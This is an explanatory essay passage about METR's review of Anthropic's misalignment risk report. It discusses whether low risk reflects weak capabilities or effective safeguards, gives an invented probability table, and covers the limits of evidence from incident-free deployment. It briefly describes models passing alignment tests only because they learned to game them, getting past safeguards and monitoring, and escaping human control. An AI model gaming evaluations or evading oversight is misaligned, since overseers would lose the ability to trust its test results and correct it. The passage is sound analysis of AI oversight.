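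In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They judged Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of the company's report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

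The cause matters because two people can agree on today's risk and disagree greatly about next year's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be inclined to, and to get past the safeguards. Two forecasters assign these probabilities:

| | Capable | Inclined | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk once models are certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
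| Forecaster A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |

A year without a catastrophe would not show which of them was right, because both put the probability of one at only one in a thousand. METR has had to use this kind of evidence. Its review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, drew some of its confidence from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026). That suggests the total risk was low, but it is weak evidence about which factor kept it low.

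The same confusion could distort estimates of safety productivity. If a government required more safety research and no disaster followed, it might conclude that the research had worked when the models had been too weak to cause a disaster. It would then expect too much from the same policy once models were stronger. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied partly on models' limited capabilities, which have grown quickly since.

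Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' claims about safety are still too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned to pass such tests in training. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it.

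Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the eleven-week assessment, explaining that the information could help other developers go faster. Even the people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Publishing it would let more people check forecasts about speed, but if Anthropic is right, it would also help the company's rivals catch up.
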